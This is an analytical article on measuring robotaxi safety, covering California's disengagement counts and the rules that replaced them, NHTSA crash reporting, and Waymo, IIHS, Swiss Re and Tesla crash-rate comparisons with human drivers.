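The count also left out most of the driving that mattered to the public, because companies did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. In the year to November 2024, all companies together reported about 4.5 million test miles in California, about a third of Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco alone in 2024.

A bill before the California Legislature in 2024 would have required disengagement reports in both testing and deployment from July 2025. In February 2026 the DMV confirmed that deployed vehicles were still exempt. It isn't clear how much those reports would have revealed, because a car with an empty driver's seat has nobody to take over. Juliussen (2024) noted in *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023* that companies reported few disengagements in driverless testing, where only hardware or software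 faults could cause one.

If miles per disengagement had measured readiness, Waymo's figure should have risen as the company removed its test drivers. It rose until 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, but by 2023 it had fallen to 17,311 miles. It had recovered only to 19,234 by 2025, while the driverless service in San Francisco grew from almost nothing to millions of miles a year. Luck is unlikely to explain the fall, because Waymo had 212 disengagements in 2023 and would have had about 123 at the 2020 rate.

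The rate most likely worsened because Waymo changed what it tested. Once the cars could handle ordinary San Francisco streets without a driver, those easy miles were no longer included in the count, and test drivers spent more of their time on new vehicles and unfamiliar roads. Waymo said in 2021 that the rate could not predict real-world performance because its testing covered different vehicles, software and surroundings. The DMV data do not separate these kinds of testing, so some part of the software may have gotten worse. Judged by this rate alone, Waymo would have seemed further from driverless service in 2023 than in 2020.

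### What the count was good for

Developers disliked the measure, and some of their objections were self-serving. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder, wrote in January 2020 that it was "a myth" that disengagements showed whether a vehicle was ready for commercial use. A year later, Cruise's blog was promoting its own improved rate. The rules already called for companies to explain the circumstances of each disengagement. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in automated driving, told Claims Journal that some of the criticism of the measure was valid but that companies could have explained those circumstances better.

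Claims Journal also called the data the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. The data were much better for identifying weak systems than for ranking strong ones. Apple's test cars averaged about one mile per disengagement in 2018, and Toyota reported 1,215 disengagements in 2,875 miles in 2020. A car that needs help every few minutes is not close to becoming a robotaxi. Some of these companies may have counted more events as disengagements than Waymo did, but that could not plausibly explain the gap between two miles per disengagement and 30,000.

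Nuro's drop from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025 is harder to interpret. Consumer Watchdog treated it as evidence that Uber's planned service with Nuro was unsafe, but Nuro may equally well have moved its tests to harder streets. The 2025 figure is low enough that a regulator should ask which explanation is right before letting the cars carry passengers without a driver. Few outsiders would have known to raise the question without the annual report.

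This defence is weakest for Tesla. Companies did not have to report tests of systems below Level 3, so the reports never included supervised driving by Tesla's customers. For 2019, Tesla reported a single 12-mile trip around its Palo Alto headquarters, with no disengagements.

### What replaced it

The California DMV published draft rules in April 2025 and revised them that December. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the DMV explained that commenters wanted a narrower count because reporting every routine deactivation was potentially burdensome. When it adopted the rules, the DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it had dropped disengagement counts because reporting them "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

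That judgement is fair for comparisons between leading companies but too harsh for systems like Apple's in 2018. The DMV could have kept the old count alongside the new ones for a few years.

The new rules took effect on 28 April 2026 as part of a wider revision of the state's permits. Four measures do the work that disengagements used to do:

- **System-failure takeovers.** A company must report each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) defines such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the ADS "from reliably performing its portion of the dynamic driving task on a sustained basis", including cases where its performance is degraded. Precautionary takeovers no longer count.
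- **Immobilisations.** These are stops in an active travel lane by a driverless car that cannot continue, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The report must include how long the car stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks.
- **Hard braking.** The car must slow by at least 3 metres per second, or about 7 mph, while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Only roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more count.
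- **Miles travelled** in automated mode.

The California DMV's adopted text also bars companies from leaving out a system failure on the grounds that a simulation predicted no crash. This removes one of the main ways the old counts differed.

Which reports a company files depends on its permit, as set out in California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026):

| Measure | Testing with a test driver | Driverless testing | Driverless commercial service |
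|---|---|---|---|
| System-failure takeovers | monthly | no | no |
| Immobilisations | no | monthly | quarterly |
| Hard braking | monthly | monthly | no |
| Miles travelled | monthly | monthly | quarterly |

Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. The mileage requirement may be the most useful change, because it lets the DMV calculate a crash rate for a commercial fleet even if the operator publishes no mileage.

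### What the new measures may miss

San Francisco has more experience of robotaxis than almost any other city. Its transport agency did not necessarily oppose dropping disengagements, but it called the December draft's new definition of a system failure "entirely subjective" (SFMTA, 2025). Suppose a test driver grabs the wheel because the car is passing too close to a cyclist. The old rule counted the takeover if safety required it. Under the new one, a company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned and that the software had only misjudged the gap. The DMV could reply that this is degraded performance. Until it settles such cases, companies will still be choosing what to count. That matters because poor judgement is a more worrying fault in a robotaxi than a broken sensor that the car detects for itself.

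SFMTA expected that San Francisco would probably produce no reports under the braking rule, because the city has almost no roads with a limit of 35 mph or more apart from its freeways. Cars meet most pedestrians on the city's slower streets, and a pedestrian can die when hit at well under 35 mph. The agency asked the DMV to include any hard braking that involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, but the adopted rule does not. Braking data are also ambiguous, since a sudden stop may show quick reactions or a failure to anticipate, and a car that never noticed a pedestrian would not brake at all.

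For immobilisations, SFMTA worried about cars that stop and wait for remote assistance. The rule sets no time limit, so an operator might decide that a car blocking a lane for 20 minutes was still able to continue once help arrived. The word "active", which remains in the adopted text, gives operators further discretion. SFMTA asked whether the space in front of a fire station is an active lane when no engine is coming out.

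Some failures fit none of the reporting categories. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. If a driverless car enters a closed lane and keeps moving, there is no takeover or immobilisation to report, and commercial fleets do not report hard braking. The DMV would have to learn of the incident from a crash report, a police notice or a complaint.

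SFMTA also asked for mileage by county and large city, which would have let researchers compare driving in San Francisco with driving in easier places, but the DMV did not adopt this. SFMTA was also concerned that the rules moved away from the DMV's practice of making its data public. Outsiders could at least read and criticise the disengagement reports, and the new measures will be worth more than those reports only if they get the same scrutiny.

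## Crash rates compared with human drivers

Crashes are easier to count than disengagements because nobody has to guess what the car would have done next. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with human drivers is still difficult, because the fleet's crashes, its mileage and the human benchmark come from separate sources with different rules, and the choice of rules can change the result a great deal. Among American operators, only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to make the comparison.

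### Counting the crashes

The crash counts come from NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO), which requires the companies named in it to report certain crashes on public roads if the automated driving system (ADS) was running at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. A company therefore can't leave out a crash because a test driver took over just before impact.

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires companies to report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs a tow, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Companies must report less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The order lasts until April 2028.

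Before 16 June 2025 there was no damage threshold, and companies reported almost any contact. One company reported a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Companies must still report a crash below the threshold if the automated car hit another vehicle or object, or if no other vehicle was involved. They must therefore report a crash in which a robotaxi bumps a parked car and does $500 of damage, but not one in which a human driver bumps the robotaxi and does the same damage.

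This lopsided rule suits NHTSA, which wants to find defects. But no human crash data follow the same rule, so the total number of reports can't be used to compare robotaxis with human drivers. Waymo (2025) therefore dropped its comparison of all crashes, which it had already called the least trustworthy one it published. It expected no effect on its figures for crashes that caused an injury or in which an airbag deployed, because those must still be reported.

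Many of the reported collisions are very minor. Excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company may have more reports because it has driven more.

### Building the human benchmark

Waymo bases its human-driver benchmark on police crash records and official traffic estimates for the counties where its cars operate. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano described the method in peer-reviewed papers in 2024 and 2025.

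As with deaths, the benchmark has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, across 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the rate of 1.9 crashes makes the fleet look more than 75% worse than it is.

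Waymo then adjusts for location within each city. Suppose human drivers have 5 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, human drivers with the same split would average 3.8, which is a fairer benchmark for the fleet. Waymo does this calculation for small areas of each city. It cannot adjust for time of day in the same way, because the traffic data are annual averages.

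The last adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Police records would then include only 68% of them, so Waymo divides the recorded number by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. Waymo applies this correction only to injury crashes and acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit its cities. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

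### Waymo's results through June 2026

Waymo reports that in 271.3 million driverless miles, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the human benchmark, 82% fewer in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, and 82% fewer with any injury. These figures include crashes that were not Waymo's fault, but exclude those in which the Waymo was legally parked, because police data do not count parked cars either.

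Waymo had about 3 serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance at the benchmark rate of about 0.21 per million miles. By the same Poisson method as for disengagements, a count of 3 is compatible with a true average of between 0.6 and 8.8. Dividing those limits by 58 gives a reduction of between 85% and 99%, so even this small count is enough to show a large difference from human drivers.

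That interval does not account for two weaknesses in the estimate. First, San Francisco supplies more than half of the 58 expected crashes, because its benchmark is by far the highest. If that benchmark is twice as high as it should be, correcting it would lower the expected number to about 42 and the reduction to 93%. Second, Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report records it as serious, and lists the case as unknown when it cannot get the report in time. If three of the unknown cases were serious, that alone would lower the reduction to about 90%.

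The figures for injuries and airbags rest on many more crashes, about 180 and 79 respectively, so they can support comparisons between cities:

| Area | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction in injury crashes | Reduction in airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 77% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 84% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 77% |
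| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 90% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 92% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 82% |

Waymo's injury rate varies fairly little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. The difference between Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco and its 65% reduction in Los Angeles therefore comes mostly from the benchmarks, not from its cars crashing much less often in San Francisco than elsewhere.

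The overall results have been steady, with Waymo reporting reductions of 92%, 83% and 82% for the same three outcomes at 170.7 million miles. Over a longer period, its airbag crash rate fell by roughly half, with 34 crashes in the first 71.1 million miles and about 45 in the next 200 million. The human benchmark hardly changed, from 1.65 to 1.61 per million miles, which suggests that the fall came from better software rather than easier streets.

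### An independent count

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) accounted for unreported crashes by counting only the robotaxi crashes that a person would have reported, rather than by raising the human figure.

The analysis started with SGO records from July 2021 to December 2024 for all companies with Level 4 vehicles, which came to 977 incidents after duplicates were removed. It excluded incidents that happened off public roads, involved no real crash or took place while a human was driving, along with two that had no usable description, leaving 736.

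For each incident, the researchers read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. An inflated airbag always counted as yes. A person complaining of pain but leaving the scene generally counted as no. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they did. They answered yes for 80 incidents and maybe for 79, and kept both groups, together 22% of the 736.

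Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a driverless Waymo. Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles in the period, so its rate was 1.28 such crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers on non-freeway roads in the same urban areas was 4.06. The 68% reduction already mentioned comes from comparing these two rates, and its 95% interval is 60% to 75%.

| Area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Rate per million miles, Waymo | Rate per million miles, human | Difference | Difference, injury crashes only |
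|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −81% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −77% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% | no Waymo injury crashes |
| All | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −81% |

The Austin result is based on only two crashes, too few to show whether Waymo's crash rate there was above or below the human rate. The true rate could have been anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high.

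The human average in the bottom row gives Los Angeles far more weight than its share of Waymo's miles. If each city's human rate is weighted by Waymo's miles there, the human average falls to 3.84 and the reduction is 67%, so the mix of cities does not explain the result.

The judgement about what people would report is a bigger source of doubt. Teoh and colleagues checked their answers against the federal data and found signs of police involvement in 68% of the crashes they had marked yes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the noes. There were many noes, so if the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless incidents, the police were involved in about 83 of them, not 64. A later study used a language model to apply a similar test and classed 27% of the incidents as reportable, which would imply about 79. Either number would put Waymo about 60% below human drivers. The IIHS estimate of a 68% reduction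 may therefore be a little generous, but all three estimates show a large reduction.

Earlier studies also found that self-driving cars crashed less often than human drivers. Kusano and colleagues found 55% fewer police-reported crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, and a 2017 study by Teoh and Kidd found a 64% lower crash rate for Google's test cars.

### Why San Francisco looks so different

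Waymo's own analysis shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, the best result among its large cities. The IIHS study shows 35% fewer crashes there, the worst result apart from Austin. Most of this disagreement disappears when both analyses use the same measure.

The 35% covers all police-reportable crashes, including those that only damaged vehicles. According to Waymo, police data in California systematically miss these damage-only crashes. The IIHS numbers are consistent with this. In the San Francisco area, 53% of the crashes that police recorded for human drivers involved an injury, compared with 43% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix. San Francisco's share is probably high because police there record few of the crashes that injure no one, which makes the human crash rate look low. Arizona's lower damage threshold, $300 against California's $1,000, explains some of the difference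 from Phoenix but none of the difference from Los Angeles.

Counting only injury crashes, the IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than human drivers', about the same reduction as in Los Angeles. The San Francisco figure is based on only five Waymo crashes, but it doesn't suggest that Waymo does unusually badly there.

Location probably accounts for most of the rest of the difference. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues covered the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's driverless cars stayed roughly within the city. Waymo's benchmark also gives most weight to the streets its cars use most, and dense streets have more crashes per mile. Its human injury rate for San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, or about 4.6 without the correction for unreported crashes, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study.

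A possible error in the mileage data has a smaller effect. The official mileage for human drivers in the San Francisco area jumped from 8.2 billion miles in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, which lowered their crash rate. If the 2023 mileage also applied to 2024, Waymo's reduction there would be 41% instead of 35%.

Waymo's approach to location is better in principle, since a driver in a quiet suburb across the bay is a poor comparison for a taxi in the city centre. But it makes the benchmark depend on a model, so a sceptic may prefer the simpler benchmark. A strict comparison would set Waymo's own broad injury count, 0.67 per million miles, against the IIHS figure of 1.27, without adjusting for location or unreported human crashes. Waymo's rate would still be 47% lower. The airbag comparison needs no correction for unreported injuries, so Waymo's 84% reduction on that measure is probably the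 best single estimate for San Francisco.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police records or on anyone's interpretation of crash reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims that other people made against Waymo with claims against human drivers, using a benchmark matched to postcodes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. That is 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers would have had.

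Claims also come closer than crash counts to measuring fault. If a driver runs into the back of a stationary Waymo, the crash is counted but is unlikely to lead to a successful claim against Waymo. The numbers are again small, though. Waymo had two injury claims where human drivers would have had about 25, which is compatible with a true reduction of anything from about 71% to 99%. The study is also less independent than the IIHS work because Waymo took part in it.

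### What kinds of crash remain

Waymo's crash reductions vary by crash type. At the benchmark rate, its cars would have been in about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they were in 15. They had 2 injury crashes involving no other vehicle or road user, against 72 expected. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 against 169 expected, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. For airbag crashes, the reductions in head-on collisions (9 against 13 expected) and secondary crashes (19 against 30) are too small to rule out chance.

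Other drivers cause most of the rear-end crashes involving Waymos. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes in the IIHS study, another driver ran into a Waymo 13 times and a Waymo ran into another vehicle twice. Per mile, Waymos hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers every company that files under the SGO. It compares the share of their crashes that were of each type with the shares in a national sample of police-reported crashes. This method does not require mileage data, but it cannot show whether a company's vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers do. Teoh and colleagues had warned that reading crash descriptions by hand could not keep up with growing fleets, and Jang used a language model to sort them.

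The full collection contained 2,450 incidents, 828 of them from the years covered by the human data. Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless-car crashes than of human crashes under each of several definitions of a reportable crash. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on the definition. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

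The model's crash type matched the companies' structured data in only 74% of the cases Jang could check. This disagreement matters little for single-vehicle crashes, because the model found all 59 known cases and its errors made such crashes look too common. Jang could not check the turning crashes directly, but the model would have had to miss more than half of them for its errors alone to produce the difference.

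Jang compared how often automated cars rear-ended another vehicle with how often they were rear-ended. For human drivers the two are equally common, a ratio of 1. For driverless cars the ratio was 0.12, or about one to eight. Leaving out the dominant operator gave a similar ratio, 0.14, but with an interval from 0 to 0.45.

The IIHS study found that drivers ran into Waymos 40% less often per mile than they ran into each other, though with only 13 cases the uncertainty interval just reaches the human rate. If robotaxis commonly caused these collisions by braking abruptly, Waymo's rate should be higher than the human one. Unnecessary stops can cause particular crashes, but they have not given Waymo more rear-end collisions per mile than human drivers have.

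### Objections and replies

Waymo supplies the mileage and writes the crash descriptions, and its employees designed the benchmark. The IIHS researchers built their own benchmark and made their own judgements, but still relied on Waymo's mileage and descriptions.

Inaccurate mileage is the lesser concern. Waymo would have to have overstated its miles more than fivefold to erase the 82% reduction in injury crashes, and California now collects mileage for comparison. Hiding injury crashes would break a federal order, and the other people involved could go to the police, a lawyer or a newspaper. It could still happen, since NHTSA penalised Cruise for not fully reporting a 2023 crash that injured a pedestrian. But an operator would have to hide hundreds of injury crashes to produce Waymo's result.

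The wording of the companies' crash descriptions is a more realistic worry. Jang found 26 crashes in which the damage recorded in the structured data showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. The language model, working from the descriptions, classified only 7 the same way, so Jang based the rear-end ratio on the structured data. Findings that depend on the descriptions deserve less confidence than counts of airbag deployments. One such finding is the IIHS judgement that Waymo was the likely or possible main contributor to 10 of its 64 driverless crashes.

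Both analyses exclude freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, so the comparison is fair for other roads. It doesn't cover freeway driving, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the study areas took place.

**Many of the cars were empty.** Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Jang puts the share at 52% for all driverless crashes. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so a fleet can have fewer injury crashes without driving any better. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause injuries.

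This bias in the injury figures is serious, but it has a limited effect on the result. Among the more severe crashes Jang studied, 28% of all driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 44% of those with someone in the car. If Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion, from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, it would still be 72% below the benchmark. The comparison of airbag deployments, which happen whether or not anyone is on board, shows an 82% reduction. The bias also doesn't affect pedestrian injuries, since pedestrians are as exposed to an empty car as to an occupied one.

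Empty cars add traffic, and Teoh and colleagues note that extra driving could reduce or reverse the benefit to the public. But at Waymo's current injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced to cancel that benefit.

Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower impacts cause less severe injuries, so this difference could make Waymo's record look better than it should, particularly on serious injuries. Nobody has published human or Waymo mileage by speed limit, so researchers cannot correct for the difference directly. Waymo's adjustment for location should account for part of it, because it compares driving in the same neighbourhoods, but Waymo's cars might still use side streets where most people take the main road.

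Other differences may bias the comparison against Waymo. In the same study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, against 27% for human drivers. If that is because taxis work late, the benchmark understates how often humans would crash driving the same hours, since their crash rates are generally higher late at night. The size of these opposing effects is unknown. Slow streets are a good reason not to treat 95% as exact, but they could hardly explain a gap between 58 serious crashes and 3.

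The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars because Waymo is measuring its effect on the roads as they are. A passenger who would otherwise have driven sober in a new car may want a stricter comparison. The Swiss Re study accounts for the car's age by also comparing Waymo with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's reductions were only slightly smaller in that comparison, at 86% for property damage claims and 90% for injury claims.

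A rough way to compare Waymo with sober drivers is to lower the human benchmark by 40%, which is probably the most that sober drivers' fatal crash rate falls below the average. Human drivers would then have had about 35 serious crashes instead of 58, and Waymo's reduction would be 91% for serious crashes and 70% for airbag crashes. The airbag figure probably understates Waymo's reduction, because alcohol plays a smaller part in ordinary crashes than in fatal ones.

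Professional drivers are another natural comparison for a robotaxi. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) tried this comparison in San Francisco, using crash and mileage reports for human Uber drivers. At the time, Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles there. The paper found that automated cars with a test driver on board crashed about as often as the human drivers. Waymo says no public data on taxi or ride-hailing drivers currently supports a comparison across all levels of crash severity.

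## Tesla, Zoox and other fleets with too little public data

No national rule requires robotaxi companies to report their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most American fleets. Companies also don't have to disclose whether a person was supervising the cars, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

Tesla is the most useful case because its driverless service is growing quickly and it has disclosed just enough mileage for a rough calculation.

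### Tesla's miles

Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025 with a human monitor in each car. That October, the company announced that the Austin fleet had driven more than 250,000 miles, which VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary* (2025) describes as driven "without anyone in the driver's seat". The monitor was in the front passenger seat, so these were not driverless miles.

Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company. By July, driverless rides had spread to Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) still listed a safety driver for the San Francisco Bay Area, where the cars used the supervised software that Tesla sells to customers.

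Tesla has described its mileage differently each time:

| Date | Miles | What they were |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 250,000 | Austin only, driver's seat empty, monitor on board |
| 22 July 2026 | 380,000 | No monitor in the car |
| Early September 2026 | just over 1 million | "Unsupervised" |
| 30 September 2026 | nearly 2 million | Driverless |
| 2 December 2026 | over 10 million | "Autonomous" |

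The July figure was part of a total of 2.5 million miles travelled by paying customers, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026), so about 85% of that distance had a person supervising from inside the car. The figure for the end of September, nearly 3.2 million kilometres, comes from 苏's *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (2026).

The unexplained December total may consist entirely of driverless miles, because the driverless total roughly doubled during September and would have reached about 10 million by early December at the same pace. But Tesla's supervised rides had already covered more than 2 million miles by July, so the driverless portion could be much smaller. The September figure is therefore the latest one that is safe to use.

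### Tesla's crashes

Motorhead counted 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. The driverless crashes first appeared in May 2026, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September.

On 22 July, Tesla's AI chief said there had been "zero notable incidents" in the company's first 380,000 driverless miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). NHTSA's data include six driverless crashes from May and June alone, so the claim depends on what Tesla considers notable.

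Twenty-four crashes in nearly 2 million miles is about 12 per million miles. A count of 24 is compatible with a true average of 15.4 to 35.7 by the same Poisson method as for Waymo, which gives a range of about 8 to 18 per million miles.

Tesla's crash rate is not directly comparable with the much lower rate for human drivers in Austin, 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles, because federal reports include many events that nobody would take to the police. In September 2026 a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one of its two passengers later said they had sought medical care. Tesla filed this as a minor injury with hospitalisation, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. This is probably the one driverless crash with a hospital visit that Motorhead mentions for August and September.

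In the IIHS data, about 17% of Waymo's driverless incidents were serious enough that a person might have reported them. If the same share held for Tesla, about 4 of its 24 crashes would be that serious, and its rate would be about 2 per million miles, lower than the human rate. If half of them were, the rate would be about 6 per million miles, clearly higher than the human rate. Tesla's share is probably above 17%, because the federal order now leaves out many small scrapes that Waymo had to report. Finding the actual share would require reading a description of each crash.

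Companies can withhold parts of those descriptions as confidential. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the 2021–2024 descriptions they read, and some companies had blacked out entire descriptions. Tesla's driverless rides began after that period, and at least some of its recent descriptions are readable, including the one about the pothole.

Comparing Tesla's reports with all of Waymo's avoids judging which crashes matter. Waymo had 372 driverless incidents on public roads in 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, or 7.4 per million miles. Tesla's rate of 12 per million miles is higher, even though Waymo was reporting under a stricter rule. Tesla's cars also drove on easier streets in Houston, Miami, Tampa and Orlando, where its service areas in July were in neighbourhoods outside the centres with less traffic, according to The Standard.

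This comparison is concerning but could easily be wrong. The Standard presents the 380,000 miles as part of the distance paying customers travelled, while Compton presents them as the distance the fleet drove. If Tesla counts only miles with a passenger, and its cars drive equally far without one, the rate falls to about 6 per million and the difference from Waymo disappears. Teoh and colleagues removed parking-lot scrapes and events that were not really crashes from Waymo's count, and the Tesla count may still include some.

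Injury crashes are too rare to show how safe a fleet is after 2 million miles. Human drivers in Austin would have had about three over that distance, so a fleet with one or two could be either safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

The trend in the crash rate is also disputed. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles, but Tesla's mileage figures suggest the opposite for the driverless cars. Those cars had about 18 crashes in roughly their first million miles, up to early September, and 6 in nearly a million more by the end of that month. If the underlying rate had not changed, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Late crash reports could still narrow the gap, and the calculation relies on two round mileage figures that Tesla chose to announce.

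### Crashes with a remote driver

A remote operator was driving the car in five of Tesla's 43 crashes, including three since the monitors left. Motorhead found that in four of the five, the robotaxi had stopped or could not proceed on its own before the operator took control. None of the more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 describes a remote person driving at the time of a crash.

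Tesla reported the automated system as engaged in all five cases. This may be correct, since the federal order covers any crash within 30 seconds of automated driving. But in two of the reports, Tesla did not mark the remote operator in the field meant for it, and only the description mentions the operator. If Tesla had withheld those descriptions, outsiders would have blamed the software for a person's driving.

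These crashes are evidence about the whole service, because passengers are exposed to the remote driver's mistakes as well as the software's. They also suggest that Tesla sometimes has someone drive a stuck car remotely. To judge how often this happens, an outsider would need the total number of remote-driving sessions, not just the number that ended in a crash.

Tesla's Cybercab had been in eight crashes about two months after it began carrying passengers, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Tesla's announced totals combine the Cybercab and the Model Y, so we can't tell whether eight crashes is a high number.

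### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla's best-known safety claim is about Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the software in customers' own cars, rather than its robotaxis. According to Motorhead, Tesla promotes the software as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. It had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September 2026.

Tesla's claimed rate for supervised driving covers only major collisions, so it leaves out the low-speed bumps that make up most robotaxi reports. That is defensible, as Waymo also emphasises severe crashes, but it means nobody can compare the supervised rate with Tesla's robotaxi crash count.

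The mix of roads also affects crash rates. In Tesla's October 2026 safety report, 42% of the miles were off the highway, up from 36% in November 2025. If a human driver had 2 major crashes per million miles on city streets and 0.5 on freeways, they would average 1.55 if 70% of their miles were on city streets. With Tesla's mix of roads, the same driver would average 1.13, about a quarter less, without driving any better. Averages across all roads can therefore make the software look safer than it is, though not by a factor of nine.

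The choice of human drivers for comparison probably makes a larger difference. Tesla owners driving the same models by hand on the same roads would be a stricter benchmark than the average driver, but still an imperfect one, because owners decide when to switch the software on. If they take over before a confusing set of roadworks, any crash there counts against human driving.

Airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance have recently risen faster than subscriptions. The newsletter Motorhead counted 950 such crashes from January to September 2026, 414 of them off the highway. The growth rates it gives imply about 350 in the same months of 2025. Subscriptions rose by 67% over the year, so the crash rate per mile rose unless the average subscriber used the software about 60% more. Usage may have grown that much, and the federal count may include Tesla's older and simpler driver assistance.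 The shift towards city streets explains little of the increase, because highway crashes alone rose by 160%.

Even perfect figures of this kind would not show whether the car can drive alone. Suppose the software makes a mistake that would cause a major crash every 20,000 miles, and the driver catches 99 out of 100 of these mistakes. The car would then have a major crash every 2 million miles with the driver, but every 20,000 miles without one. Outsiders cannot separate the driver's contribution from the software's without knowing how often drivers intervened and what would have happened if they had not. Tesla says in its financial updates that the supervised software "does not make the vehicle autonomous".

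### The case for a large supervised fleet

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has described its technology as "a general solution that works anywhere", whereas Waymo prepares each city separately. Supporters of Tesla's approach can point to its customer fleet, which had driven 6 billion supervised miles by October 2025.

The argument is strong for finding faults. A hazard that turns up once every 10 million miles would have occurred about 600 times in those 6 billion miles, but probably not at all in Tesla's 2 million driverless miles. Tesla can study what the software was about to do each time an owner takes over, and its customers drive in far more places and kinds of weather than any taxi fleet. A bigger fleet might reveal problems like Waymo's trouble with flooded roads sooner.

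Tesla's record of supervised miles is weaker as proof that the faults are gone, partly because those miles were driven on customers' software and robotaxis use a modified version. Tesla could make a good case by publishing takeovers per mile for each software version, with an estimate of how many prevented a crash. These figures would have the weaknesses of California's disengagement counts, but a sample of billions of miles would remove most of the chance variation.

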